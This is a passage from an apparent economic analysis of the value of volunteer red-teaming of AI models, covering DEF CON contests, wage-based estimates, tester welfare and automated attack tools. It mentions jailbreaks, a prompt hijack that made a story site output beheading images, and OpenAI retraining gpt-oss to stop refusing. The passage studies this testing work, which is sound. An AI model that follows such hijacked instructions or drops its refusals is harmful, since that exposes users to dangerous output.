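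The House report shows that businesses use these models but does not show what they would pay to have them tested. The committees reviewed internal evaluation records, which suggests that at least some companies do their own checks. The $1 million example assumes this kind of duplicated work, but a company may be checking whether a model summarises support calls well rather than whether it is safe. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says companies will "as always" ignore security and safety to cut upfront costs. If he is right, a finding could be useful to hundreds of companies and still have almost no demand-side value as measured by what they would spend.

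### The $24.8 billion in unrealised savings

Nagle and Yue put a dollar value on open models using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of AI models. OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Between May and September 2025, closed models processed about 80% of the text on OpenRouter and earned about 96% of the revenue. Yet open models cost far less and scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science.

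For each week that summer, the researchers looked for closed models that had a cheaper open rival with a better benchmark score. Alibaba's Qwen 235B, for example, outscored OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the science test and cost $0.18 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1. They calculated what users would have saved by switching. The median saving across their methods was 70.6% of total spending. In a market estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025, that would be $24.8 billion a year. Estimates under other assumptions range from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

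They also estimated that users would pay only $350 million to $1.23 billion more if open models disappeared and they had to switch to the cheapest closed model that performed at least as well. This is much closer to the calculation Whitacre wanted for software, because it assumes that users would buy a substitute rather than build one. It also gives some support to the earlier defence about missing data, because OpenRouter supplied the prices that Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou lacked.

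Neither estimate measures the value of safety testing. The $24.8 billion is a possible saving on running models, and much of it would come out of the revenue of companies that sell closed models. The data also exclude models that people have retrained or run on their own machines, including many that volunteers test.

Safety may nevertheless explain part of the $24.8 billion. Nagle and Yue list ten possible reasons why customers pay more for closed models. One is that standard benchmarks may miss qualities such as safety, on which closed models might be better. Others include the cost of switching, legal accountability and mistaken beliefs about open models. Nagle and Yue can't tell how much each reason contributes, and Nagle's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* says that how organisations weigh safety and reliability is still an open question.

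If customers avoid open models because nobody has shown them to be safe, good test results could persuade some to switch and save money. If testing led enough customers to switch to achieve 1% of the potential savings, again an illustrative figure, they would save $248 million a year. But tests can also find that a cheap model is dangerous. That finding might be worth a great deal to a company about to adopt the model, and it would reduce the $24.8 billion in potential savings.

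## Would hired testers find the same flaws?

The estimates of $5,000 and $1 million for a volunteer's published test, and $723 for the nurse's twenty hours, all depend on the assumption that somebody could have bought the same work. Some people who study volunteering object to treating paid and unpaid work as interchangeable, and some who study red-teaming have more specific objections.

### The case against substitution

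United Nations Volunteers' *2026 State of the World's Volunteerism Report* (2025) warns that relying only on hours and their economic value risks reducing volunteering to "a mere substitute for paid labour". Such figures leave out the benefits to volunteers' well-being and to trust within a community. United Nations Volunteers doesn't reject replacement cost, which it describes as clear and easy to compare across countries, but it worries that people will mistake the result for the full value of the work.

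Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, who work at Microsoft Research, argue that what testers count as harm depends partly on who they are and who employs them. Social media companies first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful content, and often underestimated the harms that women, ethnic minorities and people with stigmatised sexual identities faced. Employees who test AI may likewise have little training in languages, culture or law, because their employers neither ask for it nor reward it. They may be unable to refuse an assignment, and confidentiality agreements may keep them from raising concerns in public.

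If this is right, a company that replaced its volunteers with employees would get a different set of findings, however much it paid. But Gillespie and colleagues based their essay on the history of content moderation and their own related research, and didn't compare what paid and unpaid testers find. The essay gives a reason to expect a difference but doesn't show how large it is.

The argument also combines several advantages volunteers might have: independence from the developer, a wider range of languages and backgrounds, freedom to choose what to test and publish, and the number of attempts a crowd can make. An employer may be able to buy only some of these.

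### Who volunteers, and why

The best evidence on volunteers' motives comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023). It draws on interviews with 28 people who were trying to make language models misbehave in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release. Some did this for a living, but most did it in their own time, mainly out of curiosity or for fun. One described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in something he hadn't meant to try.

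Many also worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. One wanted to show that OpenAI's chief executive did not have the technology under control. Others had more practical motives, such as keeping up with their field or getting attention online. One admitted to the "banal" reason that he wanted to be hired to do it.

The interviewees had varied jobs, including penetration tester, artist and stock keeper at a cannabis farm, but 24 of the 28 gave their gender as male. Inie and colleagues approached twelve people who weren't men, and only four agreed to take part. The researchers started with the people who posted most about jailbreaking, so they may have missed quieter testers. The community was also very small then, and one interviewee thought at most a dozen people on Twitter were active in it.

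These motives affect what an employer would have to replace. Someone who tests out of curiosity can follow an odd result for hours without justifying the time, but can also stop as soon as the work gets dull. Most of the interviewees had no organised way of recording their prompts or results, and many thought they should have one. An employer could insist on proper records and make sure somebody tested the dull parts too.

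### Independence can come with a salary

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI agents, shows that testers can be independent of developers without working for free. METR pays its staff mostly from donations and takes no money from AI companies. It also can't accept donations from employees of the leading developers, though the companies give it access to their models and a large amount of free use.

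Testers with this kind of independence are expensive to hire. In a forum post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR explains that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies for staff because it needs people who might otherwise work for them. Replacing an expert volunteer with an equally independent employee therefore probably costs closer to a leading company's salary than to $36.14 an hour.

Even an evaluator that refuses a developer's money may depend on the developer for access. METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under a non-disclosure agreement. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and that nobody should regard the work as an audit. In 2025 OpenAI asked METR to review its methods for testing gpt-oss before release. According to METR (2025), OpenAI would consider only recommendations that concerned catastrophic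 risks and that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR made 17 recommendations.

Neither volunteers nor METR need such an arrangement to test a model they download after its release. For open-weight models, independence depends more on timing and funding than on whether the tester gets paid. Volunteers may also have ties to developers. Inie and colleagues interviewed people whose employers included Google and Microsoft, and someone who hopes for a job at an AI company may hesitate to embarrass it.

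It is also unclear how much independence a tester needs. Singh and colleagues point out that an auditor must have no conflict of interest with the organisation under audit, whereas a traditional red team tries to improve the organisation it tests. A red team needs "independence of mind", the ability to question what everyone around it takes for granted, and an employee can have that. One academic they interviewed had tested models under contract for several companies and thought the arrangement mostly benefited both sides. But she didn't need the income, and acknowledged that people who live on this temporary work are in a different position.

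### Organisers can recruit for variety, if they know what to look for

The testers' backgrounds matter because people notice different failures. Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of expertise that red-teaming needs: knowledge of how AI systems work, knowledge of a field such as medicine, and familiarity with what particular groups find harmful. One interviewee, a physician who also works on machine learning, said that models' good results on medical licensing questions don't reflect the practice of medicine. She said that someone who practises medicine knows where a model might help and how it might fail.

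Paid and organised projects can recruit people with all three. *STAR* (2024) describes an exercise in which 225 recruited red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a company's closed model, averaging about 16 turns each. Another 286 people judged the results. When a red-teamer tried to make the model break a rule about a demographic group, members of that group assessed the conversation. Singapore's challenge brought in specialists from nine countries for similar reasons.

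Of the 28 interviewees, 24 were men, which suggests that self-selected volunteers may be less varied than a recruited team. The organisers of the 2023 DEF CON event had to remove technical barriers before people without programming skills could take part. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge that volunteer work takes a lot of effort to organise and has no obvious way to grow. They also warn that asking marginalised people to explain their own marginalisation can become exploitative, which is a reason to pay them.

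What organisers can't do is recruit for a need that nobody has recognised. Suppose each tester i has a probability pᵢ of finding a particular flaw in the time available. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose, for illustration, that the nurse has a 30% chance of finding the dosing error and a hired tester who speaks no Tagalog has a 1% chance. Twenty such testers would together have an 18% chance, and it would take 36 to match her. If the hired testers never thought to try Tagalog, their chance would be zero no matter how many there were.

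A manager who suspected the problem could hire another Tagalog-speaking nurse, but before anyone has found the flaw, the manager has to guess which of thousands of combinations of language and occupation are worth paying for. Volunteers select themselves, so nobody has to pay to find them. But nobody makes sure the right person volunteers either, and if a nurse is too tired after her shift, no one knows that her combination went untested.

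### Freedom to choose what to test

Hired testers usually work from instructions, which can limit what they find. Red-teamers in the *STAR* exercise, for example, received computer-generated assignments that specified which rule to get the model to break. Feffer and colleagues conclude from simulations that instructions limit the harms an exercise can reveal. Their attackers were AI models, so the results don't show how much instructions constrain people, but a brief to look for hate speech seems unlikely to lead anyone to check drug doses.

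Volunteers can follow up whatever catches their attention. Inie and colleagues interviewed a man who had been shown a website that generated illustrated children's stories. He realised that users could hijack its instructions, and told the person who had shown him the site how to do it. That person tried it, and the site began producing pictures of beheadings. The site was a small product, and its makers may never have thought of sending it to a professional red team.

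But volunteers don't always use this freedom to look for the most serious flaws. Interviewees described games in which players try to get a model to suggest ways of evading tax or explain how to raise the dead. Funny results also spread well online, and one person estimated that 100,000 people had seen a joke of this kind. Several interviewees questioned whether the offensive replies that drew the most attention were the most harmful.

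Some salaried people also have this freedom. Academics often choose what to study and publish the results, and Gillespie and colleagues published their criticism of the industry's labour practices while working for Microsoft.

### What 165,000 messages found

The 2023 DEF CON event is the best-known case of volunteers testing in large numbers. The Business Wire press release *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* reports 2,244 participants, who tested models from eight developers, including Meta. They exchanged an average of about 74 messages each.

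Participants made 2,702 submissions, or one for every 61 messages. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of the attempts to produce faulty maths, 61% of those involving false claims about geography and 45% of those involving legal misinformation. Participants found it much harder to get the models to break their own rules.

Volunteers might have some advantages over hired testers, and the number of attempts is the easiest of these to buy. A company could have hired people to send 165,000 messages, much as Anthropic hired several hundred crowdworkers for its early tests, and they could also have discovered that the chatbots of 2023 were bad at maths.

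Large numbers don't guarantee quality either. One practitioner complained to Singh and colleagues that developers get results from "people you pick off the street" and asked why anyone should trust them. He was talking about testers that companies hire through outside vendors, so paying people doesn't solve the problem.

### What paid evaluators can do that volunteers seldom can

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained copies of the larger model to stop refusing requests and to perform as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

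They compared the results with three other open-weight models, with OpenAI's closed o3 model and, where possible, with human experts. The retrained model answered written biology questions well but was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Overall, it performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold for dangerous capabilities. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored about as well as the released version of gpt-oss.

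SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests. The retrained model performed about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High threshold in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

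Hardly any volunteer could have done this, because it required an unreleased model, specialist test questions, expensive computing and a way of keeping the results safe. Wallace and colleagues published only a general account of their methods and did not release the retrained models. A volunteer who finds a dangerous capability after release can warn people, but it is too late to prevent the release.

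Governments can also organise controlled comparisons, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with Gray Swan. Professionals designed their contest, and a crowd did the testing.

Paid testing also has gaps. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open-weight models, which they acknowledge understates how dangerous those models could become. Two of the three rivals came out too late for SecureBio's tests. The project would not have found a dosing error in Tagalog, because it covered only biology and cybersecurity.

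Paid teams also don't always test every version. An industry practitioner told Singh and colleagues that her team red-teams major releases but not minor updates, because of the time and cost. Most altered versions of open-weight models probably have no professional testers, so an amateur who tests one usually isn't duplicating a professional's work.

### Can a better wage solve the problem?

A statistician might reply that wages can reflect differences in skill and quality. According to United Nations Volunteers, Mexico's national survey of volunteering values volunteers' time at the minimum wage but allows a higher rate for skilled work. For testing, the statistician could value a biologist's time at a biologist's salary and apply the productivity factor b to anyone who works more slowly or less carefully than a professional.

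This works when a person's skill is fairly stable across tasks. A good programmer, for example, is usually good at many programming tasks. But the nurse in the earlier example was worth 36 hired testers for one flaw, and she might be worth none for a flaw in how the model writes software. Her productivity depends on the flaw, which nobody knows about until somebody finds it. A statistician who sets b after seeing her result is therefore valuing what she found rather than the hours she worked.

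The formula also has no term for who pays the wage. A dinner is the same whether a family or a charity hires the cook, but the payer matters for an independent safety test. If the developer hired the nurse, she might have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and she would have a reason to keep her client happy. Her result could be just as accurate, but a clinic would have less reason to trust it. Most of this problem would disappear if a foundation paid her the same amount.

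A replacement-cost estimate for independent testing therefore has to specify the tester's employer as well as their occupation. A developer's contractor may be the cheapest person who can run the test, but they wouldn't provide an equivalent service in Shabman and Batie's sense.

Payment might also change what volunteers look for. At DEF CON in 2024, the $50 reward kept at least one talented participant going, but it also attracted jailbreaks that people could mass-produce. This evidence is thin and concerns payment by result. A steady wage might have no such effect, and Inie and colleagues interviewed at least one person who would have welcomed one.

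A wage is also only part of the cost of employing a red-teamer. Gillespie and colleagues compare the work to content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress. Testers may have to imagine themselves as harassers or traffickers and then read what the model produces. A volunteer at home can stop at any time, but an employer that expects people to continue should provide counselling and time away from the worst material. Organised volunteering has overheads too, such as volunteer managers and expenses, so a fair comparison would include both sets of costs.

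### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared paid and unpaid testers on the same model. The nearest evidence is about skill. In a study by Yu and colleagues, cited by Inie and colleagues, 92 people tried to jailbreak chatbots. People without specialist training could do it, though those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to succeed more often.

Comparing past exercises wouldn't establish whether hired testers find the same flaws as volunteers. Feffer and colleagues identify thirteen ways exercises differ, including the participants' expertise and the time allowed, which ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. If a volunteer event and a hired team found different flaws, pay would be only one of many possible reasons.

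Open-weight models would make a proper experiment fairly easy, because everyone could test an identical copy. Researchers could give volunteers and a hired team the same brief and the same number of hours, then sort their reports into distinct flaws. If the volunteers found 40 flaws and the hired team found 60, with 10 in common, the hired team would have replaced a quarter of the volunteers' findings.

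That result would be hard to interpret alone, because a model might have so many flaws that any two groups would find mostly different ones. The researchers would therefore need a second hired team. If it also found only a quarter of the first hired team's flaws, there would be no sign that volunteers were special. If it found three quarters, the volunteers would seem to be finding flaws that professionals miss. Another group of volunteers, given no brief, could show how much the freedom to choose matters.

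### Which work a wage can price

Until somebody runs such an experiment, the answer has to depend on the kind of work. Hired people could most easily take over maintaining testing tools, running established benchmarks and sending large numbers of routine prompts. A programmer who fixes a bug in HarmBench provides much the same service with or without a salary, and anyone can inspect the code. A specialist wage is a reasonable price for this kind of work. The employer matters more when somebody has to decide what a benchmark should measure, because a developer might prefer tests on which its own models do well.

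Other volunteer work complements paid testing, meaning that each makes the other more useful. Professional red-teamers told Inie and colleagues that they built their early methods for testing language models by copying what Twitter users were already doing. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) found that researchers commonly took up the subject after seeing people get around safeguards and share the results online. The nurse's post could similarly lead a company to check dosing advice in fifty languages. Volunteers who test altered models, or check a developer's claims after release, also cover what paid teams leave out. We can use wages to estimate what volunteers' labour would cost, but spending that amount on more hired hours wouldn't necessarily produce the same findings.

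Some volunteer activity neither replaces paid testing nor adds much to it. Someone who gets a model to explain how to raise the dead may enjoy it but produce nothing a tester could use. Public events also teach people how AI systems fail, which Singh and colleagues consider one of the events' main purposes. This learning may be valuable, but a participant can't pay someone else to do it for her, so the time she spends on it fails the third-party criterion.

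## How many hours, and at what price? A worked estimate

Even where a wage is a fair price for volunteers' work, valuing that work also requires an estimate of the hours. The contest at DEF CON in August 2024, in which 495 people looked for flaws in the open model OLMo, is a good test case because the organisers published the numbers of participants, reports and prizes. They didn't publish the hours, so every total here is an illustration. The wages date from 2025 and 2026, so the totals estimate what it would cost to hire people to repeat the event now.

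### Which hours count

Under the United Nations handbook, unpaid work counts as volunteering only if it mainly benefits someone other than the person doing it. Testing a model and reporting its flaws to the people who use it meets this condition, but removing a model's safeguards to write violent fiction for one's own amusement does not, even if the techniques are the same. The handbook also excludes activities intended to cause harm.

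Play that leads to a public finding is harder to classify. Suppose a man spends three hours one evening trying to make a model say absurd things, notices that it reveals people's home addresses, and spends another 40 minutes writing it up. One could argue for counting the whole evening, since enjoyment doesn't disqualify a volunteer and he wouldn't have found the flaw without the search. On the other hand, he would have spent those three hours the same way even if he had found nothing.

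A reasonable compromise is to start counting when he begins collecting evidence for other people, and to include the earlier play only in a separate, higher estimate. Under this rule, however, his 40 minutes would count as zero if he did no other volunteering that month, because the handbook requires at least an hour of work during the survey period.

Most people at DEF CON were clearly testing for others, but some of their hours might still not count. AI Village, which hosted the contest, said its main objective was "to teach how professionals evaluate ML models", and the handbook excludes unpaid work done as part of a training programme. A strict statistician would leave out time in the training workshops, and perhaps some of the time beginners spent testing. Other participants may have been there as part of their jobs. The winner of the prize for best single submission wrote about it for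 CSET, which may have paid for the trip.

Prize money also affects who counts as a volunteer. The handbook allows volunteers to receive small payments if these total less than a third of the local wage. If participants spent between 2 and 12 hours each, the $7,400 in prizes averages between $1.25 and $7.47 an hour, well under a third of $36.14. But the security engineer who won $2,350 doesn't count as a volunteer under this rule, because he earned about $168 an hour even if he worked the full 14 hours in which the contest accepted reports.

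The handbook's account could include work done for OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI, because it is a nonprofit. The account excludes unpaid work for a for-profit company, so it would leave out people who entered OpenAI's Kaggle contest and won nothing. But someone who tested the same OpenAI model at home to warn other users would count as a direct volunteer.

### Why most of the hours leave no trace

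People who test models at home mostly post their successes. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) shows how much effort this can hide. The researchers work for Dreadnode, a security company whose Crucible platform supplied the interface that most DEF CON participants used. Their data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 other Crucible challenges over 400 days.

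Fewer than 2% of these attempts succeeded, and 41% of the users never solved a challenge. On an ordinary forum, those users would probably have posted nothing. The others might have posted one prompt that worked and left out dozens that failed.

The number of attempts varied so widely between users that multiplying the number of successes by a typical number of failures wouldn't give a reliable estimate of total attempts. The median user made 18 attempts and the mean was 128. One user made 37,698, or nearly 18% of the total.

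### Four ways to measure the time

Contest logs are the most detailed source. Mulla and colleagues grouped attempts into sessions much as the Reddit study grouped moderators' actions, but allowed gaps of up to five minutes instead of one, which gives people more time to read a reply and think. People who solved a challenge spent a median of 22 minutes on it, compared with 42 minutes for those who failed, so counting only successful work would miss the efforts that typically took longer.

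Logs can also overstate the hours worked, because a script may send prompts for hours while its owner is asleep. They can understate them too, because a person may work for hours without sending a prompt. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, for example, the winner describes talking to an organiser and learning from a blog post and a paper what the judges meant by a flaw. Farley, in *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, recalls swapping ideas with another hacker in the weeks before the event.

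Time diaries would capture reading, preparation and tests at home. But volunteers who agree to keep one are probably keener than most, and they may test more because they know someone is counting their hours.

Researchers could estimate the hours of people who maintain testing tools from the public history of changes to the code. That history shows when somebody saved a change but not how long they thought about it, and it captures little of the time people spend answering questions. The estimate would also be too high for anyone who has an AI system write the code.

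Surveys can reach people who leave no public record. But respondents may misremember their hours, and the most active testers are probably the most likely to reply.

Combining logs with survey answers helps in estimating hours. Anthropic calibrated its logs with 69 survey answers and estimated that people spent 3,241 to 7,417 hours attacking its first set of filters. The top of this range is 2.3 times the bottom, even though the company could see every message.

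### Hours at DEF CON

The 495 participants spent 990 hours in total if each spent 2 hours on the contest, and 5,940 hours if each spent 12.

The higher figure, 12 hours each, is close to the maximum. According to AI Village's schedule (2024), the contest was open from 10 to 5 on Friday and Saturday, with two more hours on Sunday for wrapping up. Judges accepted reports only on the first two days, so 12 hours each would mean that everybody stayed for 86% of the 14 hours available. Some participants surely did, but the room also had a programme of talks during the contest, and the rest of a very large convention was going on outside.

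Dreadnode's published dataset from the contest's log provides a rough check on the two totals. It has about 121,000 rows. If each row is one prompt and its reply, the lower total works out to 29 seconds per prompt and the higher one to nearly three minutes.

The previous year's event suggests how long each message takes. Participants in 2023 had 50-minute sessions, according to OODA Loop's event listing, *AI Village*. If each of the 2,244 people counted by Business Wire took one full session, they spent 1,870 hours sending 165,000 messages, or about 41 seconds per message. At that pace, the 121,000 prompts from 2024 would have taken around 1,370 hours, or 2.8 hours per person.

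This calculation could be wrong in several ways. Some people in 2023 may have left early or come back for another session. Scripts probably sent some of the prompts in 2024. Writing the 200 reports also took time, and an hour for each would add 200 hours. Still, the average was probably much closer to 2 hours than to 12.

### The price of an hour

At the generalist rate of $36.14 an hour, 990 hours come to about $35,800 and 5,940 hours to about $214,700. At a round $100 an hour for specialists, the totals would be $99,000 and $594,000, but official statistics provide a better rate.

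The closest occupation is probably information security analyst. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts* gives a median wage of $62.11 an hour for May 2025. Independent Sector's $36.14 includes 15.3% for benefits, so the two can't be compared directly. Adding the same 15.3% raises the specialist rate to $71.61. Calculating benefits as a share of wages, which seems to be the correct method, would raise it to about $76.

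Security analysts' work only loosely resembles volunteer red-teaming. They install firewalls, monitor networks and plan for emergencies, and few spend their days testing chatbots with adversarial prompts. Their pay also varies widely, from less than about $36 an hour for the lowest-paid tenth to more than $96 for the highest-paid tenth.

An advertisement for this exact job suggests that the median is nevertheless about right. Claru's *LLM Jailbreak Red Teamer* (2026), posted in July, offers $55 to $100 an hour for remote work in sessions of two to three hours. Testers must log every attempt, including failures, and rate the severity of the model's output. This is only one advertisement, and actual pay may differ, but the original $100 is at the top of the advertised range.

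| Hourly rate | 2 hours each (990) | 2.8 hours each (1,370) | 12 hours each (5,940) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36.14, average worker with benefits | $35,800 | $49,500 | $214,700 |
| $71.61, security analyst with benefits | $70,900 | $98,100 | $425,400 |
| $100, top of the advertised range | $99,000 | $137,000 | $594,000 |

Subtracting the $7,400 in prizes to isolate the unpaid work reduces the lowest total to $28,400 and the highest to $586,600. At the security analyst's rate, the range becomes $63,500 to $418,000, with a middle value of $90,700. The prizes make up about a fifth of the lowest total before subtraction but hardly affect the highest.

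None of these figures adjusts for productivity. If a professional could have produced the same results in three quarters of the time, every total should be a quarter lower before subtracting the prizes. But a professional might have missed some of the flaws the volunteers found.

### What the wage leaves out

Employers also pay for benefits that do not grow with each hour worked, such as health insurance. With these included, Independent Sector's figures imply that a security analyst on the median wage costs about $90.50 an hour. A customer of a security firm also pays for the firm's offices, sales staff and profit. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), a comparison of AI hacking tools, assumes that even a junior penetration tester bills at $150 an hour. At that rate, the DEF CON hours would cost between $148,500 and $891,000.

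Computing is another cost. McGregor and colleagues thank Google for supplying laptops, Dreadnode for keeping the servers running and the UK's AI Safety Institute for example code, but they don't put a price on any of it. Home testers have to provide their own equipment, and the cost will depend heavily on whether a model runs on a laptop or needs rented processors.

In addition to the 495 volunteer participants, AI Village had volunteers who helped run the event, and some of them worked with participants to improve their reports. If there were 40 AI Village volunteers and each worked 14 hours (both numbers are invented), they would add 560 hours, more than half the lower estimate for the participants.

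At a specialist's rate of $71.61 an hour, the 100 hours assumed earlier for reviewing the reports would cost $7,161, almost as much as the organisers paid in prizes. Some of the reviewers were on salary, so this is mostly a cost to their employers rather than unpaid work, but anyone replacing the event would have to pay it.

Legal risk is harder to price. Participants at DEF CON had the developer's permission, but people who test models elsewhere may be breaking the terms of use. McGregor and colleagues call for policies that give independent testers a "safe harbor", or protection from legal action. Volunteers face this risk without the lawyers and insurance a company would have. If one project in 10,000 led to a legal bill of $50,000, again as an illustration, the average cost would be $5 per project. Although that average is small, the possibility of a $50,000 bill may stop a cautious person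 from testing at all.

### The strain on testers

Some testing is also distressing. The most detailed measurements come from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, a study of 20 students and graduates of South Korea's regional universities, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to those from universities in Seoul. The participants spent 45 minutes trying to get chatbots to insult people like themselves. Afterwards, they reported much more distress and negative emotion than before. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of them because of their reactions. Participants described a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well.

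Yet 14 of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short. Their self-esteem did not change significantly, and some felt they were protecting others from harm. The study had no comparison group, and it deliberately recruited people whom the stereotype had hurt, after excluding seven applicants who showed signs of possible trauma. It is therefore weak evidence of how a hacker feels after getting OLMo to make up a law.

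Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, argue that red-teaming can be harder on people than content moderation because testers help to create the disturbing material. They cite research in which red-teamers reported poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (distress at having acted against one's own values). They also mention a talk at the same 2024 DEF CON where four of Meta's red-teamers asked the audience to be kind to their red teams. Much of their argument relies on comparisons with other jobs, such as acting and war photography, and they acknowledge that testers in an Anthropic study felt positively about the work.

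Little direct research exists on how common these problems are. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), an earlier version of the essay by Gillespie and colleagues, points out that volunteers get only as much support as the organisers are willing to provide. People who test alone have no organiser to provide it.

The Korean study gives some idea of what proper support might cost. Its sessions lasted 120 to 150 minutes, including 45 minutes of testing, so an employer paying for the whole session would pay for about three hours per hour of testing. Much of the extra time went on interviews and questionnaires that ordinary work wouldn't need, but a responsible employer would still have to allow for briefings and breaks. If these added 20 minutes to each hour with disturbing material, the labour cost of that hour would rise by a third.

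The cost of support shouldn't be added to every estimate. The advertised rate for jailbreakers may already include extra pay for unpleasant work, so adding support could count the same cost twice. A security analyst's wage is less likely to include that extra pay. The calculation estimates what an employer would spend on support, not how much harm an unsupported volunteer suffers.

### When software is the cheapest replacement

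The estimate so far is based on replacing each volunteer with another person. Under Shabman and Batie's rule, the replacement should be the cheapest substitute that provides the same service, which for some of the work is now software.

Most of the evidence on prices comes from attacks on computer networks. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) found that one version of an AI system called ARTEMIS cost $18.21 an hour to run. The average US penetration tester earns $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), ARTEMIS placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. However, it tended to report a flaw and move on at once, while the best human testers were more likely to keep investigating. In one case, it missed a far more serious problem in a product where it had already reported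 a flaw.

The cost gap was wider in *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration*, published in October 2026. One AI system made 31 confirmed findings in a practice network for $112.40. Similar coverage from a junior tester would have cost an estimated $1,200 to $2,400, roughly 10 to 21 times as much. Nobody hired a junior tester to check that estimate, and the network was deliberately easy to attack. The comparison also leaves out the judgement and advice on repairs a human tester would provide.

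*AutoRedClaw* (2026) is closer to AI safety because its software targets AI agents. Each successful attack cost at most ten cents to generate on average, so the first 500, which covered all nine risk categories on the researchers' list, cost at most about $50. DEF CON's organisers paid an average of $37 per flaw report, but a flaw report is much more than a successful attack. Covering every listed category also doesn't help with risks that nobody listed.

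Mulla and colleagues compared automated and manual testing on the same challenges. People who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand. Part of this gap may reflect who chose to automate and when, because people had little reason to write a script for a challenge they could solve in five minutes. In this case the software made testers more productive but did not replace them, since more than half of the automated efforts also included some manual work.

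People and software also tend to find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that human testers often miss strange-looking inputs that automated methods discover. People have also invented attacks that automated systems don't naturally produce, and some of these work on many models.

A mixed replacement is therefore more realistic than either extreme. If software can do a share *a* of the work at a cost of *c* for each hour it replaces, the value of H volunteer hours becomes

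V = H × [(1 − a) × w + a × c]

where w is the hourly rate for a person. Suppose software could do 60% of the DEF CON work at a tenth of the security analyst's rate. The 5,940 hours would then be worth $195,700 instead of $425,400, and the 990 hours would be worth $32,600 instead of $70,900. Both totals fall by 54%, although the volunteers have done exactly the same work. Paying people to check the software's findings would cancel some of the reduction.

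Whether this fall is an error depends on what the total is for. An organisation budgeting in case its volunteers leave should use the lower figure, because it would be foolish to hire people for work that software does equally well. The lower figure is also correct for someone claiming that volunteers save a developer money, since they can't save more than the cheapest alternative would cost.

A statistician comparing volunteers' labour with paid labour should keep using the wage, because the handbook values a task at what a hired worker earns for it, even if a machine could do it. Cheaper software should then affect the total only if it changes wages or the number of hours people volunteer. It would be a mistake to report a lower figure based on the price of software as a decline in volunteering, or to conclude from it that the flaws matter less.

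Software prices from October 2026 are relevant to repeating the contest now, but they shouldn't be used to value what volunteers did in August 2024, when an organiser couldn't have bought the same tools.

### Which assumptions matter most

In the Reddit study, the choice of wage affected the estimate more than the uncertainty about hours did. For DEF CON, the hours are the larger source of uncertainty, because nobody appears to have worked them out from the log. Anyone with the dataset could probably narrow the range of hours considerably by separating scripted prompts from human ones and measuring the gaps between prompts.

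| Assumption | Choices compared | Higher total divided by lower |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per participant | 2 or 12 | 6 |
| Hourly rate | $36.14 or $100 | 2.8 |
| Work that software can do at a tenth of the cost | 60% or none | 2.2 |
| Type of replacement | Employee at $71.61 or security firm at $150 | 2.1 |
| Participants who count as volunteers | Half or all | 2 |
| Prize money | Subtracted or ignored | 1.01 to 1.3 |

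## Would anyone pay for the findings, and do they make anyone safer?

Hiring people to repeat the DEF CON contest would cost about $98,100, using the middle estimate of hours and a security analyst's rate. That figure measures the contest's value only if somebody would pay it once the volunteers stopped coming. The organisers set aside $10,000 for prizes and also provided judges and equipment. They may have been willing to pay more, but had no reason to offer it while hundreds of people would take part for little or nothing. Still, nobody has shown that they or anyone else would have paid $98,100.

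### Who would pay if the volunteers stopped?

Developers have the most direct interest in their own models, and a few have spent significant money on testing them. OpenAI offered $500,000 for flaws in gpt-oss-20b and ran its own worst-case tests before release. IBM has a standing offer to pay for flaws in Granite. Both companies have business customers who might leave after a scandal.

Most developers leave less evidence of spending. Casper and colleagues identified the ten most-downloaded organisations that released open-weight language models in 2025 and read the technical report for each one's most popular model. Six reports described, at least briefly, how the developer had screened training data for safety. Only the gpt-oss report covered tests of what happens when someone deliberately retrains the model to do harm. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may run tests they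 don't write about, but they also think private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust safeguards for advanced open-weight models.

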